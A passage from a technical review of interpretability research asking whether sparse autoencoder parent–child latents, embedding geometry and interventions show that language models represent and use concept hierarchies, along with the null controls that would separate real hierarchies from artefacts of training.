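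The H-SAE, despite its name, is a different design from Luo and colleagues' HSAE. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane and colleagues give every parent latent a small SAE of its own, which usually contains 16 children. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + cⱼ)

where the sum runs over the active parents, zⱼ and dⱼ are the strength and direction of parent j, and cⱼ is the contribution of a single child of that parent. The children of one parent share a subspace with only a few dimensions. This follows a proposal by Park and colleagues, in which a language model represents "corgi" as the vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

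On Gemma 2 2B, the H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and it had less absorption. Muchane and colleagues also translated English sentences and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token in each language. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 latents were not shared for the H-SAE, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE, so the H-SAE's general latents seem to depend somewhat less on language. Some of its families also make sense, such as a parent for airports with children for American airports and for airport size.

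However, the design gives every parent 16 children, whether its concept has 3 special cases or 100, and prevents any child from firing without its parent. The children also make the dictionary 17 times as large, so better reconstruction doesn't by itself show that the activations are hierarchical.

Cao and colleagues compared Tree, Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and TopK SAEs with the same number of latents. They sampled 100 parents from each SAE and trained a probe for each candidate child. A pair passed if both latents were among the five whose directions best matched the probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than the other designs, even when the researchers found the pairs by comparing activations instead of using the built-in links. This is an improvement in the dictionary, but training promotes the alignment that the test measures. The TopK SAEs are more informative about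 the model, because their training has no term for parents and children. In them, pairs with higher coverage tended to pass more often, so coverage is a useful clue, although some unrelated pairs also have high coverage.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

The tests so far examine the latents' firing and direction, but they test meaning only indirectly. Grandien and colleagues drew on research about taxonomies to list seven requirements for a sound one. The table shows how each would apply to a parent latent for tennis and a child latent for tennis rackets.

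| What it concerns | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | Interpretability | Each latent stands for a recognisable concept |
| Structure | Hierarchical abstractness | "Tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" |
| Structure | Sibling similarity | The children of "tennis" resemble one another |
| Activations | Activation implication | "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does |
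| Activations | Activation dominance | "Tennis" usually fires at least as strongly as "tennis racket" |
| Activations | Frequent refinement | When "tennis" fires, at least one of its children often does too |
| Activations | Conditional correlation | "Tennis" fires more strongly when its children do |

They measure all seven without human labels. They estimate how specific a latent is by calculating how similar the images that activate it are to one another, giving more weight to stronger activations. They measure abstractness by counting how often the child is more specific than the parent. They checked this measure on ImageNet, an image collection with a human-made category hierarchy, and the child category was more specific in 94% of links.

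Activation implication is the same quantity as coverage. A low value is a sign of ordinary absorption, where the parent does not fire when the child does. Grandien and colleagues call this hard absorption. In soft absorption, the parent still fires, but more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Suppose the parent feature always has strength 1, and the child latent supplies half a unit of the parent's direction for each unit of its own strength. When the child fires at 0.2, 0.6 and 1, the parent latent only has to supply 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Activation implication is 100%, even though the parent latent's activation falls as the child's rises.

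Conditional correlation detects this. It takes all inputs on which at least one child is active and computes the rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child. In the example, it is −1. The measure assumes that a parent's strength should rise with its child's, but a model may not work that way. If "dog" had the same strength for every dog while "labrador" varied, even a perfect dictionary would show no positive correlation. So a clearly negative value is better evidence of soft absorption than a value near zero.

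Grandien and colleagues applied the measures to several SAE designs, each with about 6,100 latents. The H-SAE has built-in links. For the other designs, they linked latents whose activations met a 90% coverage threshold, then removed small or very crowded parts of the resulting graph. The table shows averages for CLIP image embeddings. It includes one Matryoshka SAE with nested widths, like that of Bussmann and colleagues, and another that has to reconstruct the embedding under a series of limits on the number of active latents, from 64 to all 6,144.

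| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents on the third level or deeper | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 0.19 |
| Matryoshka, nested widths | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 0.25 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 0.08 |

Most of these hierarchies have only two levels. The clear exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity. Its latents became clearly more specific from the first level to the second, but hardly any more specific below that. About 1,700 of its latents also fired on largely the same images as their closest sibling. Many of the deeper links may therefore connect near-duplicates rather than concepts and their special cases.

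The matching-pursuit SAE had no hierarchy because its latents with similar directions seldom fire together. Grandien and colleagues could build one by linking latents with correlated activations instead, but the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of these links, and the parent was active on only 12% of the child's inputs.

Soft absorption occurred in every design where it could be measured. The average conditional correlation was positive, but in each case a substantial number of parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. The Matryoshka SAEs generally met the activation requirements better than the ordinary SAE, but didn't eliminate the problem.

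The results for two other vision models, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, were similar, though DINOv2, which learned from images alone, had smaller hierarchies. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how SAEs are trained, not from the models. The similar results across models support this, but they didn't independently measure how hierarchical each model's activations are.

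The H-SAE's main weakness was in what its features meant. The images that activated a child were hardly more alike than random images, and parents were nearly always more specific than their children, which is the reverse of the order a taxonomy requires. For example, one parent activated on scenes of nature and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that subject.

This conflicts with the sensible families that Muchane and colleagues found in text, and the dictionary's size may be part of the reason. With 32 of 361 parents active at a time, the average parent fires on about 9% of images, compared with 0.2% of tokens in the text dictionary, which has about 16,000 parents. A parent that fires on so many images may have no coherent set of 16 special cases. The result is a serious failure of this H-SAE, but it doesn't show that the design always fails.

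The cophenetic correlations in the table are lower than the 0.63 for the circle of months, but they aren't comparable with it because Grandien and colleagues had to adapt the measure to hierarchies whose parents are concepts, not merge points. They correlated the similarity of two latents with the depth of their closest common ancestor. In a two-level hierarchy, this depth only shows whether two latents are siblings. Only 0.26% of pairs in the H-SAE are siblings, which keeps the correlation low however similar siblings are. A value of 0.08 would mean that siblings are about 1.5 standard deviations more similar than other pairs. So a small coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that siblings are unrelated, and the measure can't rank designs with very different shares of sibling pairs.

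Two of the extracted families would be unacceptable in a taxonomy but may still describe CLIP accurately. In one, a parent latent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. In the other, angels appear among the birds. CLIP learned from captions, and the word "pool" connects swimming and billiards. A test of whether the links make sense to people can therefore reject a grouping that the model uses.

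### A special case or a shared context?

Two latents can also fire together because one thing tends to appear in the context of another. Muchane and colleagues describe an H-SAE parent for the Bay Area with a child for Stanford, and another parent for marriage with a child for divorce. Stanford is in the Bay Area but is not a kind of Bay Area, and a divorce is not a kind of marriage. Containment is taxonomic if the child is a special case of the parent, but in these pairs it is merely predictive, because the child's presence makes the parent's context likely.

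Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tried to count how often each occurs. They trained TopK SAEs on seven training checkpoints of Pythia-160M and followed latents from one checkpoint to the next. Fifty-one latents kept stable firing patterns for most of training. They then linked a broad latent to a narrower one if most of the narrower latent's tokens also activated the broad one, the two fired together more than twice as often as chance would predict, and the link reappeared in at least 80% of random resamples of the data.

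A link counted as taxonomic if its two latents shared at least four of the eight tokens that most strongly activated each, and as predictive otherwise. Of the 916 links in the hierarchy below the 51 stable latents, 99.6% were predictive, and the linked latents shared less than one token on average. Of 3,409 links elsewhere, 95.2% were predictive.

One of the stable latents fires on words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "Although", "Despite" and "However". The latents below it include ones for hashtags, fragments between slashes, and paragraph boundaries. Stecher and colleagues count only three of the broader latents below it as real special cases, and attribute the other links to where the tokens tend to occur in text. A diagram of this family would look like a hierarchy from general to specific, but most of its links do not represent kinds of sentence opening.

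The 99.6% figure probably exaggerates the difference, though, because the test can miss real special cases. For example, a latent for "short" is by definition a special case of a latent for words starting with S. But its eight strongest tokens might all be variants of "short", while those of the broad latent could be eight quite different words. The two would then share at most a token or two, and the test would count the link as predictive. The broader the parent, the less likely a single child is to account for half of its strongest tokens.

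The dictionaries may also have been too crude to contain many special cases. Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on 256,000 activation vectors (4,000 steps with batches of 64), whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. Stecher and colleagues also counted only latents that fired on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens, which would have excluded a latent for something as narrow as a breed of dog.

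## Does the model represent a hierarchy independently of the dictionary?

Nearly all the parent–child pairs examined so far came from trained dictionaries, so flaws in the dictionaries could have distorted or even created them. If a model's activations contain a hierarchy, it should also be detectable by methods that train no dictionary. In the best-known attempt, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out what a hierarchy should look like at a language model's output, then looked for it in two models.

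### What a hierarchy should look like

To predict the next token, a language model compares its final activation vector x with a vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. The log odds between two tokens are

log(P(y₁)/P(y₀)) = x · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

Adding a vector v to x therefore changes these log odds by v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), whatever the text is about.

Park and colleagues define a concept by the set of tokens it applies to, so "mammal" is below "animal" because every mammal word is also an animal word. A vector represents "animal" if adding it makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two of them. If it also favoured "cat" over "dog", it would be a mixture of "animal" and something more specific. All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with the vector. Park and colleagues place the origin so that all other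 words have a dot product of zero, and choose the vector's length so that

v_animal · g(y) = ‖v_animal‖² for every animal word y

Once concepts have lengths as well as directions, one can add and subtract them. The difference v_mammal − v_animal changes the odds between mammals and other animals. Adding v_animal must leave those odds alone, and from this Park and colleagues prove that

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

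The vector for a child concept is thus its parent's vector plus a perpendicular offset, as in the earlier example of labradors and dogs. Muchane and colleagues built this geometry into their H-SAE, so their results can't be an independent test of it.

A similar prediction applies to sibling concepts. The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" must form a triangle, because if they lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammals and birds. In general, k mutually exclusive concepts form a simplex with k corners, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

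Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. The theory requires coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as a text's language and the sex of the person it describes, are perpendicular. Park and colleagues approximate these coordinates by whitening the unembeddings, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Without whitening, the offsets were not perpendicular to the parents. Researchers usually compare SAE directions in the original coordinates, so the prediction doesn't apply directly to those comparisons.

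### The test on WordNet

WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb categories from it, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. For each category, they estimated a vector along which its words vary little but differ from other words.

The researchers first estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The held-out words mostly had projections near the predicted value of 1, and random words had projections near 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words' projections also fell to about 0. This is good evidence that words in the same category share a component in the model.

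The offset from parent to child was also nearly perpendicular to the parent throughout the noun hierarchy. Sibling categories had similar vectors, as they should if they share a parent component, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Results for verbs, and for nouns in Llama 3 8B, were much the same.

### Do invented categories give the same result?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any groups of words would show this geometry. Random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma 2B, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Whitening brings the unembeddings even closer to perpendicular. It could make them exactly perpendicular if the space had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, but Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens.

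Their example is an invented category, "blegg", which contains the tokens a, b and c and has a subcategory containing only a. Suppose the three tokens have perpendicular vectors of length one, and each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. The dot product of "blegg" with itself is then 1/3, and so is its dot product with a. The offset from "blegg" to its subcategory is therefore exactly perpendicular to "blegg", even though neither category means anything. (The critique uses sums instead of averages, for which this particular result fails.)

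High dimensions alone would not produce this result. If a parent and child had perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the parent and the offset would be −0.71, because the offset is the child minus the parent. The result also depends on the child's words being among those that define the parent.

Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on several controls. In one, the categories were five lists of about 100 unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". In another, they replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones. Both controls produced plots like those for real animal categories, including the simplices. With a list of emotions, words for joy were centred near zero on the axis for sadness, though the researchers expected opposites to have negative values.

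Replying on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described such baselines in a revised version of the paper. Park also objected that the emotion plot didn't include an estimated vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine similarity with sadness was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The similarity between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, so the method does not always find perpendicular vectors.

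One of the new baselines replaced each category's parent with a random category, which moved the cosine far from zero. This adds little, since unrelated perpendicular vectors would also give a cosine of −0.71. Another baseline shuffled the unembeddings but kept the nested word lists, and the offsets were still perpendicular to the parents. This supports the critics, because the overlap between the word lists was evidently enough to produce the perpendicularity by itself.

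Park and colleagues then removed much of the overlap by estimating each category's vector from its own random 70% of words. The cosines stayed near zero with real unembeddings but fell to around −0.2 with shuffled ones. A simple calculation gives about −0.19 for averages over separate samples, assuming that all the words have perpendicular vectors of equal length and the parent has three times as many words as the child. Real words give cosines closer to zero because they share a component, so it matters less which ones are sampled.

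The revised test therefore supports a real parent component that is about as strong in each subcategory as in the whole category. The critique is right about the original evidence for perpendicular offsets, but it doesn't explain this result. It is also right that simplices alone show very little, since a few points in a high-dimensional space almost always form one. Park replies that the words should also cluster at the corners, but they do so only roughly.

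### Hierarchies learned from word statistics

A shared component doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the geometry to patterns in which words appear near each other in text. Words that are close in WordNet appear near each other more often than chance predicts, and this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. In their fit for organisms, each additional step multiplies the excess by about 0.29.

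Nava and Wyart prove that word vectors learned from such statistics separate the broadest branches first. For organisms, the main directions of variation separate plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in Gemma 2B's unembeddings and in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns one vector per word. Vectors computed from the fitted curve alone also had offsets nearly perpendicular to their parents.

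A hierarchy that a model learned from word statistics is still in the model. But if word2vec has much the same geometry, finding the hierarchy in a language model is weak evidence that the model uses it in its computation. Both studies of Gemma also examined only single words at the output, whereas researchers usually train SAEs on activations from earlier layers.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) looked at those earlier layers using a hierarchy they designed. They invented eight entities and placed them at the ends of a binary tree with three levels of branching. The closer two entities were in the tree, the more invented properties they shared. The researchers mixed sentences stating each entity's properties, but not its categories, into the continued training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

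Clustering the entities' activations after this training recovered the tree exactly in OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly in Pythia 160M. Clustering always returns a tree, but it did not return this one before the training, so the structure came from the training data.

The models' predictions changed too. When the training text gave a property to only one entity, the models came to assign that property a higher probability for the entity's sibling than comparable properties from other categories. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. It also faded once the sentences stopped appearing, and was weaker in larger models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models need shared categories less because they can memorize individual facts quickly. If so, a hierarchy found in a small model may not exist in a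 larger one.

### What an intervention would have to show

Neither clustering nor probing can establish that later layers use a hierarchy. Even a probe's success can be misleading. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) examined methods that use a concept's word embedding to predict the properties people list for it. Assigning every concept random parent categories, so that a raven might no longer be a bird, reduced the prediction score only from 0.25 to 0.23. The drop may have been small partly because the other properties were unchanged, but the score is still a poor measure of whether the categories are right.

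If a model uses the hierarchy of dogs and their breeds, removing the general "dog" component from its activations should weaken its predictions about traits all dogs share, such as barking, for every breed, but leave the differences between breeds mostly intact. Removing the "poodle" component should affect predictions about poodles' curly coats but not predictions about labradors, and the model should still represent poodles as dogs. If the model instead stored "barks" separately for each breed, removing the "dog" component would have little effect on predictions about barking.

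The test's result depends on which direction represents the child. A labrador latent that has absorbed the parent points along the sum of "dog" and "labrador". If these components have equal lengths, removing the latent's direction from a poodle's activation vector removes half of the poodle's "dog" component. The intervention would then seem to show that the model doesn't keep siblings separate, even if it does. A fair test would use the child's offset from the parent, or a probe trained to distinguish siblings.

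Park and colleagues tried part of this test on three pairs of concepts at the model's output. Adding the parent direction, the difference between "animal" and "plant", raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. It changed the log odds between reptile and mammal words by an average of only −0.06, with the same standard deviation. Adding the parent direction therefore made the animal word more likely relative to the plant word in nearly all pairs, but had no consistent effect on the choice between reptile and mammal words.

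However, these figures follow arithmetically from the unembeddings, because the intervention comes after the last layer. The researchers also measured the effect on words they had used to estimate the vectors, and their method looks for directions along which a category's words have similar values. The experiment confirms that the geometry affects the output as predicted, but it can't show whether the model uses a hierarchy to compute its output.

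### Interventions inside the model

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, intervened in earlier layers of four models. They first fit a linear map to approximate how a model gets from "Osaka" to "Japan" in a sentence such as "Osaka is part of Japan". They then used the map to derive a direction for each parent, and tested it on branches of the hierarchy they had not used for fitting.

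They measured whether the direction that best matched a child's activations belonged to the correct parent. They then tried to change the model's answer to prompts such as "Paris is part of" by subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany. They counted a success if "Germany" became more likely than "France". The table shows results for two of their five subjects, using only examples that all four models had answered correctly beforehand.

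| Model | Organisms: parent identified | Organisms: answer changed | Research topics: parent identified | Research topics: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 53% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% | 58% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified an organism's parent 80% of the time, but intervening with them changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. So a direction can identify the parent without having much effect on what the model predicts. When the researchers fitted the map on one subject and applied it to another, identification often still worked, but the interventions succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of subjects.

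The successful interventions are evidence that models use information about parents, but not yet that they use nesting. Sakata and colleagues moved one child at a time to a new parent and checked only the parent's name. They didn't test whether changing a parent affects all its children, or whether siblings stay the same when one child changes.

The identified parents were also not always consistent with each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best matches for "dolphin" were "cetacea" at one level and "fish" at the next. The Chinese city of Leping matched India and Eastern Asia. The method identifies each level separately, so finding parents at several levels doesn't show that the model represents one level as implying the next.

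A more direct sign that a model uses a hierarchy would be inheritance, where the model applies to a child concept what it was just told about the parent. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested four models with questions such as whether corgis are "daxable" if dogs are. The models' answers matched the taxonomy 79–90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

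But the models were also more likely to answer yes when the two concepts were similar, and their answers had a correlation of between 0.59 and 0.68 with a similarity measure based on human judgments. Rodriguez and colleagues then swapped activations between prompts to find the parts of the activation space that control the answer. These parts reflected both category membership and similarity. A model might therefore extend a property from birds to robins partly because robins resemble the typical bird, which would not require a separate parent feature.

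Other work covers only parts of the problem. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tried to steer three small models towards 150 concepts by adding directions to their activations. Steering worked less often for surface features, such as emoji use and punctuation style, than for abstract concepts. But it compared unrelated broad and narrow concepts rather than parent concepts with their own children. The spelling experiments by Chanin and colleagues showed that Gemma 2 2B uses the general "starts with S" component in "short", but they didn't test whether changing one word's own component affects other S-words.

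No published study appears to have tested the full pattern inside a language model using the same parent and child concepts throughout. There is reasonable evidence that models encode some hierarchies, but much less that they use the parent-child relation in their computations.

### A real hierarchy can leave splitting uninformative

Separate evidence that a model represents a hierarchy doesn't make splitting evidence of it. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident, from probes and interventions, that a model represents a hierarchy. If a broad latent would split in 95% of dictionaries when the hierarchy exists and in 90% when it doesn't, observing a split should raise that confidence only to about 81%. These percentages are invented, but the earlier results on the L1 penalty, absorption and tiling suggest that splitting is common whether or not the hierarchy exists.

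A hierarchy may even make a dictionary harder to interpret. Park and colleagues note that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap strongly, so an SAE may have difficulty distinguishing them as separate features. They suggest representing "mammal" and "bird" by their offsets from "animal" instead. But an L1 penalty discourages such offsets because it favours absorption.

Probes can't simply replace dictionaries, though, because a researcher has to name the parent and its children before training a probe. Dictionaries can suggest hierarchies that nobody thought to look for, but there is no independent evidence for those hierarchies until someone trains and tests probes for the suggested concepts.

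## Which controls separate a real hierarchy from an imposed one?

A test result is evidence for a hierarchy only to the extent that it would be less likely without one. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | hierarchy) / P(result | no hierarchy)

In the invented example above, a split has a probability of 0.95 with a hierarchy and 0.90 without one, so seeing a split should move someone who starts at even odds to only 51% confidence in a hierarchy. A positive result on a test with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would move the same person to 89%, even though the test misses one real hierarchy in five. It would take 39 independent splits to have the same effect, and splits in one dictionary aren't independent, because the same training objective shaped all of them.

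Researchers seldom know how often their procedure reports a hierarchy when none exists. They can estimate this rate with a null control, by running the whole procedure on data or a model known to lack a hierarchy and counting the false reports. A precise estimate takes many runs. If 20 null runs produce no false reports, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), and it takes 59 runs without a false report to bring that limit below 5%.

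### What each reading predicts

"No hierarchy" could mean several things, which predict different results. The table compares the four readings of splitting on six tests. The column for the training objective assumes that the model's features are flat.

| Test | Hierarchy in the model | Training objective | Continuous feature | Broad features return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting on data with independent features | Rare | Common once there are spare latents | Rare | Only if the dictionary is too small or too sparse |
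| Parent latent at very large width | No firm prediction | Absent under an L1 penalty | Absent, with narrower tiles instead | Present alongside its children |
| Effect of relaxing sparsity | Little change in the links | Less splitting | Fewer tiles | Parent visible at smaller widths |
| Agreement of parent links across seeds and datasets | High | High across seeds, lower across datasets | Low for the cuts, high for the overall shape | High for common features |
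| Best-fitting structure | Tree | Flat model with correlated features | Ring, curve or surface | Tree only where features are nested |
| Intervening on the parent | Changes all children, keeps their differences | No consistent effect across children | Gradual shift to neighbouring values | Same as for a hierarchy, if the model uses the parent |

No row in the table separates all four readings. Relaxing the sparsity limit should reduce splitting under three of them, so a reduction would show that the limit matters but not what the model contains. Comparing how well a tree and a ring fit is a better way to identify a continuous feature, and the comparison of structural forms described earlier is one way to do this. Interventions test the strongest claim, that the model uses the hierarchy, so a model that encodes a hierarchy without using it could fail these tests.

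The predictions in the first row concern the method more than the model, and researchers can check them without a language model at all.

### Artificial data with matched frequencies

The simplest null control tests a procedure on two artificial datasets that have the same features, nested as parents and children in only one of them. If the procedure produces about as many parent–child links in both, those links are weak evidence of a real hierarchy.

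The two sets should also match in how often each feature occurs, because nesting tends to make children rarer. Suppose a parent occurs on 10% of inputs and each child is meant to occur on 1%. If the generator draws each child with probability 1% and deletes it whenever the parent is absent, each child occurs on only 0.1% of inputs. Any difference between the two sets could then be due to rarity.

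*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each child's probability by its parent's, which gives 10% in this example. If only one child can be present at a time, the generator also deletes some children that occur together, so the paper multiplies the result by one plus the expected number of competing siblings, a factor of 1.3 here. The children then occur on about 1.07% of inputs, compared with 0.86% without the second correction.

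Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees. Users can change any part of it, so a matched control without trees would be easy to build. The published variations include deeper trees but not this control.

Even with matched frequencies, a procedure might distinguish nested features from independent ones but mistake two features that merely tend to occur together for a parent and child. This is likely because, as the worked example showed, the amount by which a combined latent reduces the L1 penalty depends only on how often the features occur together. A third dataset could test for this error by letting the "child" occur without its "parent" 20% of the time while keeping the child's overall rate the same.

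A control also needs to include real nesting, to show how much of it the procedure misses. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, the best SAE design identified features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974 on the most common features. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents (4,096) as there were features, which is probably realistic. So a parent can be missing from a dictionary even when the data were built to contain it.

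Artificial data can mislead by being too simple. Every feature in this benchmark is a fixed direction, so it can't test how a procedure handles features that lie on a circle or a curve. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how many of them are nested, so a false-positive rate measured on artificial data may not hold for a language model.

The rate may not hold for another type of SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and number of active latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits active latents across a whole batch instead of for each input, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about two thirds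 of the variance. When the features varied in frequency, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

### Plascencia's 200 dictionaries

The most thorough test of nesting so far comes from an open problem in Levine's research agenda, *Math for AI Safety* (2026). Levine asks whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe. He proposes training SAEs on data with known features and varying the share of nested features from none to all. Plascencia (2026) ran part of this experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*.

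The data have 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. Each feature has a 1 in 32 chance of being present and, when present, a strength between 1 and 2. In a nested pair, the second feature can be present only when the first is. The SAEs are plain ReLU networks with an L1 penalty. Plascencia trained 20 of them in each of ten settings, using different random starts.

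The problem defines three outcomes in advance. An SAE recovers the dictionary if every feature has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to that feature. It merges two features if some latent is almost exactly a mixture of both and isn't close to either one. It splits a feature if two or more latents have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to it.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary or merged any pair of features. Splits appeared in 5 of the 20 SAEs with 512 latents and in none of the 180 with 256. The table shows averages for each setting, with similarity measured between each feature and its closest latent.

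| Pairs nested | Penalty weight | Width | Median similarity | Features above 0.90 | Features present per input | Latents active per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 123 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.59 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 123 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 80 |
| 50% | 0.0003 | 256 | 0.51 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 75 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15.4 | 6.1 | 78 |
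| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 6.1 | 115 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 122 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.54 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 120 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 115 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 6.1 | 120 |

The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but they used far too many active latents, most of which did not align with any single feature. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. Across all 200 SAEs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent met the 0.95 threshold.

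Longer training didn't help. For the setting with the best similarity at width 256, doubling the number of training steps raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, as most researchers do, gave 0.739 and was about 64 times faster. Plascencia used this cheaper method for all 165 settings in the original problem, which meant another 3,300 SAEs. Again there were no recoveries and no merges, and splits occurred only at width 512. (A third of these SAEs had 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features.)

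Trained SAEs may not reach the optima that the theory of splitting describes. Plascencia cites a proof that, for two nested features and ideal activation strengths, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. Dorrell's theorem likewise rules out an optimal dictionary in which one latent fires only when another does. Yet no SAE trained in the experiment produced a combined latent, even when every pair was nested. The experiment doesn't show why. The cause could be the simple encoder, the larger number of features, the finite data or the path that training takes.

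There are several reasons not to generalise from it. The SAEs used a plain L1 penalty and none of the techniques that researchers now use to revive inactive latents. The SAE design probably matters a great deal, because the TopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues recovered nearly every feature from data with even more features per dimension. The thresholds for counting a merge are also strict, so many latents could partly mix parent and child without meeting them.

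The small effect of nesting is hard to interpret, partly because nested features are also rarer. A nested child is present on only 1 in 1,024 inputs, compared with 1 in 32 for an independent feature. A matched control would keep the second feature of each pair at 1 in 1,024 but let it occur independently of the first. The SAEs also found so few features in any setting that nesting could not have reduced that number by much.

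A "split" in this experiment is two latents that both point along the same feature. They are closer to duplicates than to the special cases that feature splitting usually produces, such as letters and digits in base64. So the five SAEs with splits don't show that a wider dictionary creates false subcategories.

### Shuffling what fires together

Artificial data can test a procedure, but they can't show how many of the links in a particular dictionary are due to chance. A researcher can find that number by shuffling the latents' activations. The researcher records every latent's activations on a large set of inputs, then randomly rearranges each latent's activations among the inputs. This preserves each latent's firing rate and range of strengths but removes any relation between latents. The researcher then applies the linking rule again and counts the links.

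Keeping the firing rates matters because, as *Tree SAE* points out, activation coverage tends to select very frequent latents as parents. After shuffling, a parent's expected coverage of any child equals the parent's own firing rate. If a latent fires on half of all inputs, and a child fired only five times, the latent has about a 3% chance of covering all five by luck. A dictionary with 10,000 such rare latents would give this parent about 300 false children. A coverage threshold that excludes most chance matches among common latents can therefore let many through when the child is rare.

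This null is easy to reject, however. Shuffling removes every kind of association, so finding more links in the real data shows only that latents fire together more often than chance predicts. Flat features that share a topic would also produce extra links. The shuffle also changes how many latents are active on each input, which a TopK SAE holds fixed. A stricter version repeatedly finds two latents and two inputs where each latent fires on a different one of the inputs, then swaps the activations so that each latent fires on the other input instead. This preserves both the firing rates and the number of active latents per input. To control for shared topics, one could restrict the swaps to passages on the same subject.

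A shuffled control has to suit the claim it tests. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps every activation strength but randomly shuffles which latent it belongs to, using the same shuffle for every input. This tests whether reconstruction depends on pairing each strength with the right direction. It would be useless as a control for parent–child links. Latents that fired together before the shuffle would still do so under their new labels, so a linking rule based on activations would return the same tree.

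Another approach is to shuffle the concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of words from WordNet, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", in SAEs for Pythia-160M. They started from a simple cost comparison. Suppose k children are present at once, and each has its own component of length α besides the one it shares with the others. If each active latent costs λ, separate latents for the children cost λk. A single latent for the parent costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

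λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

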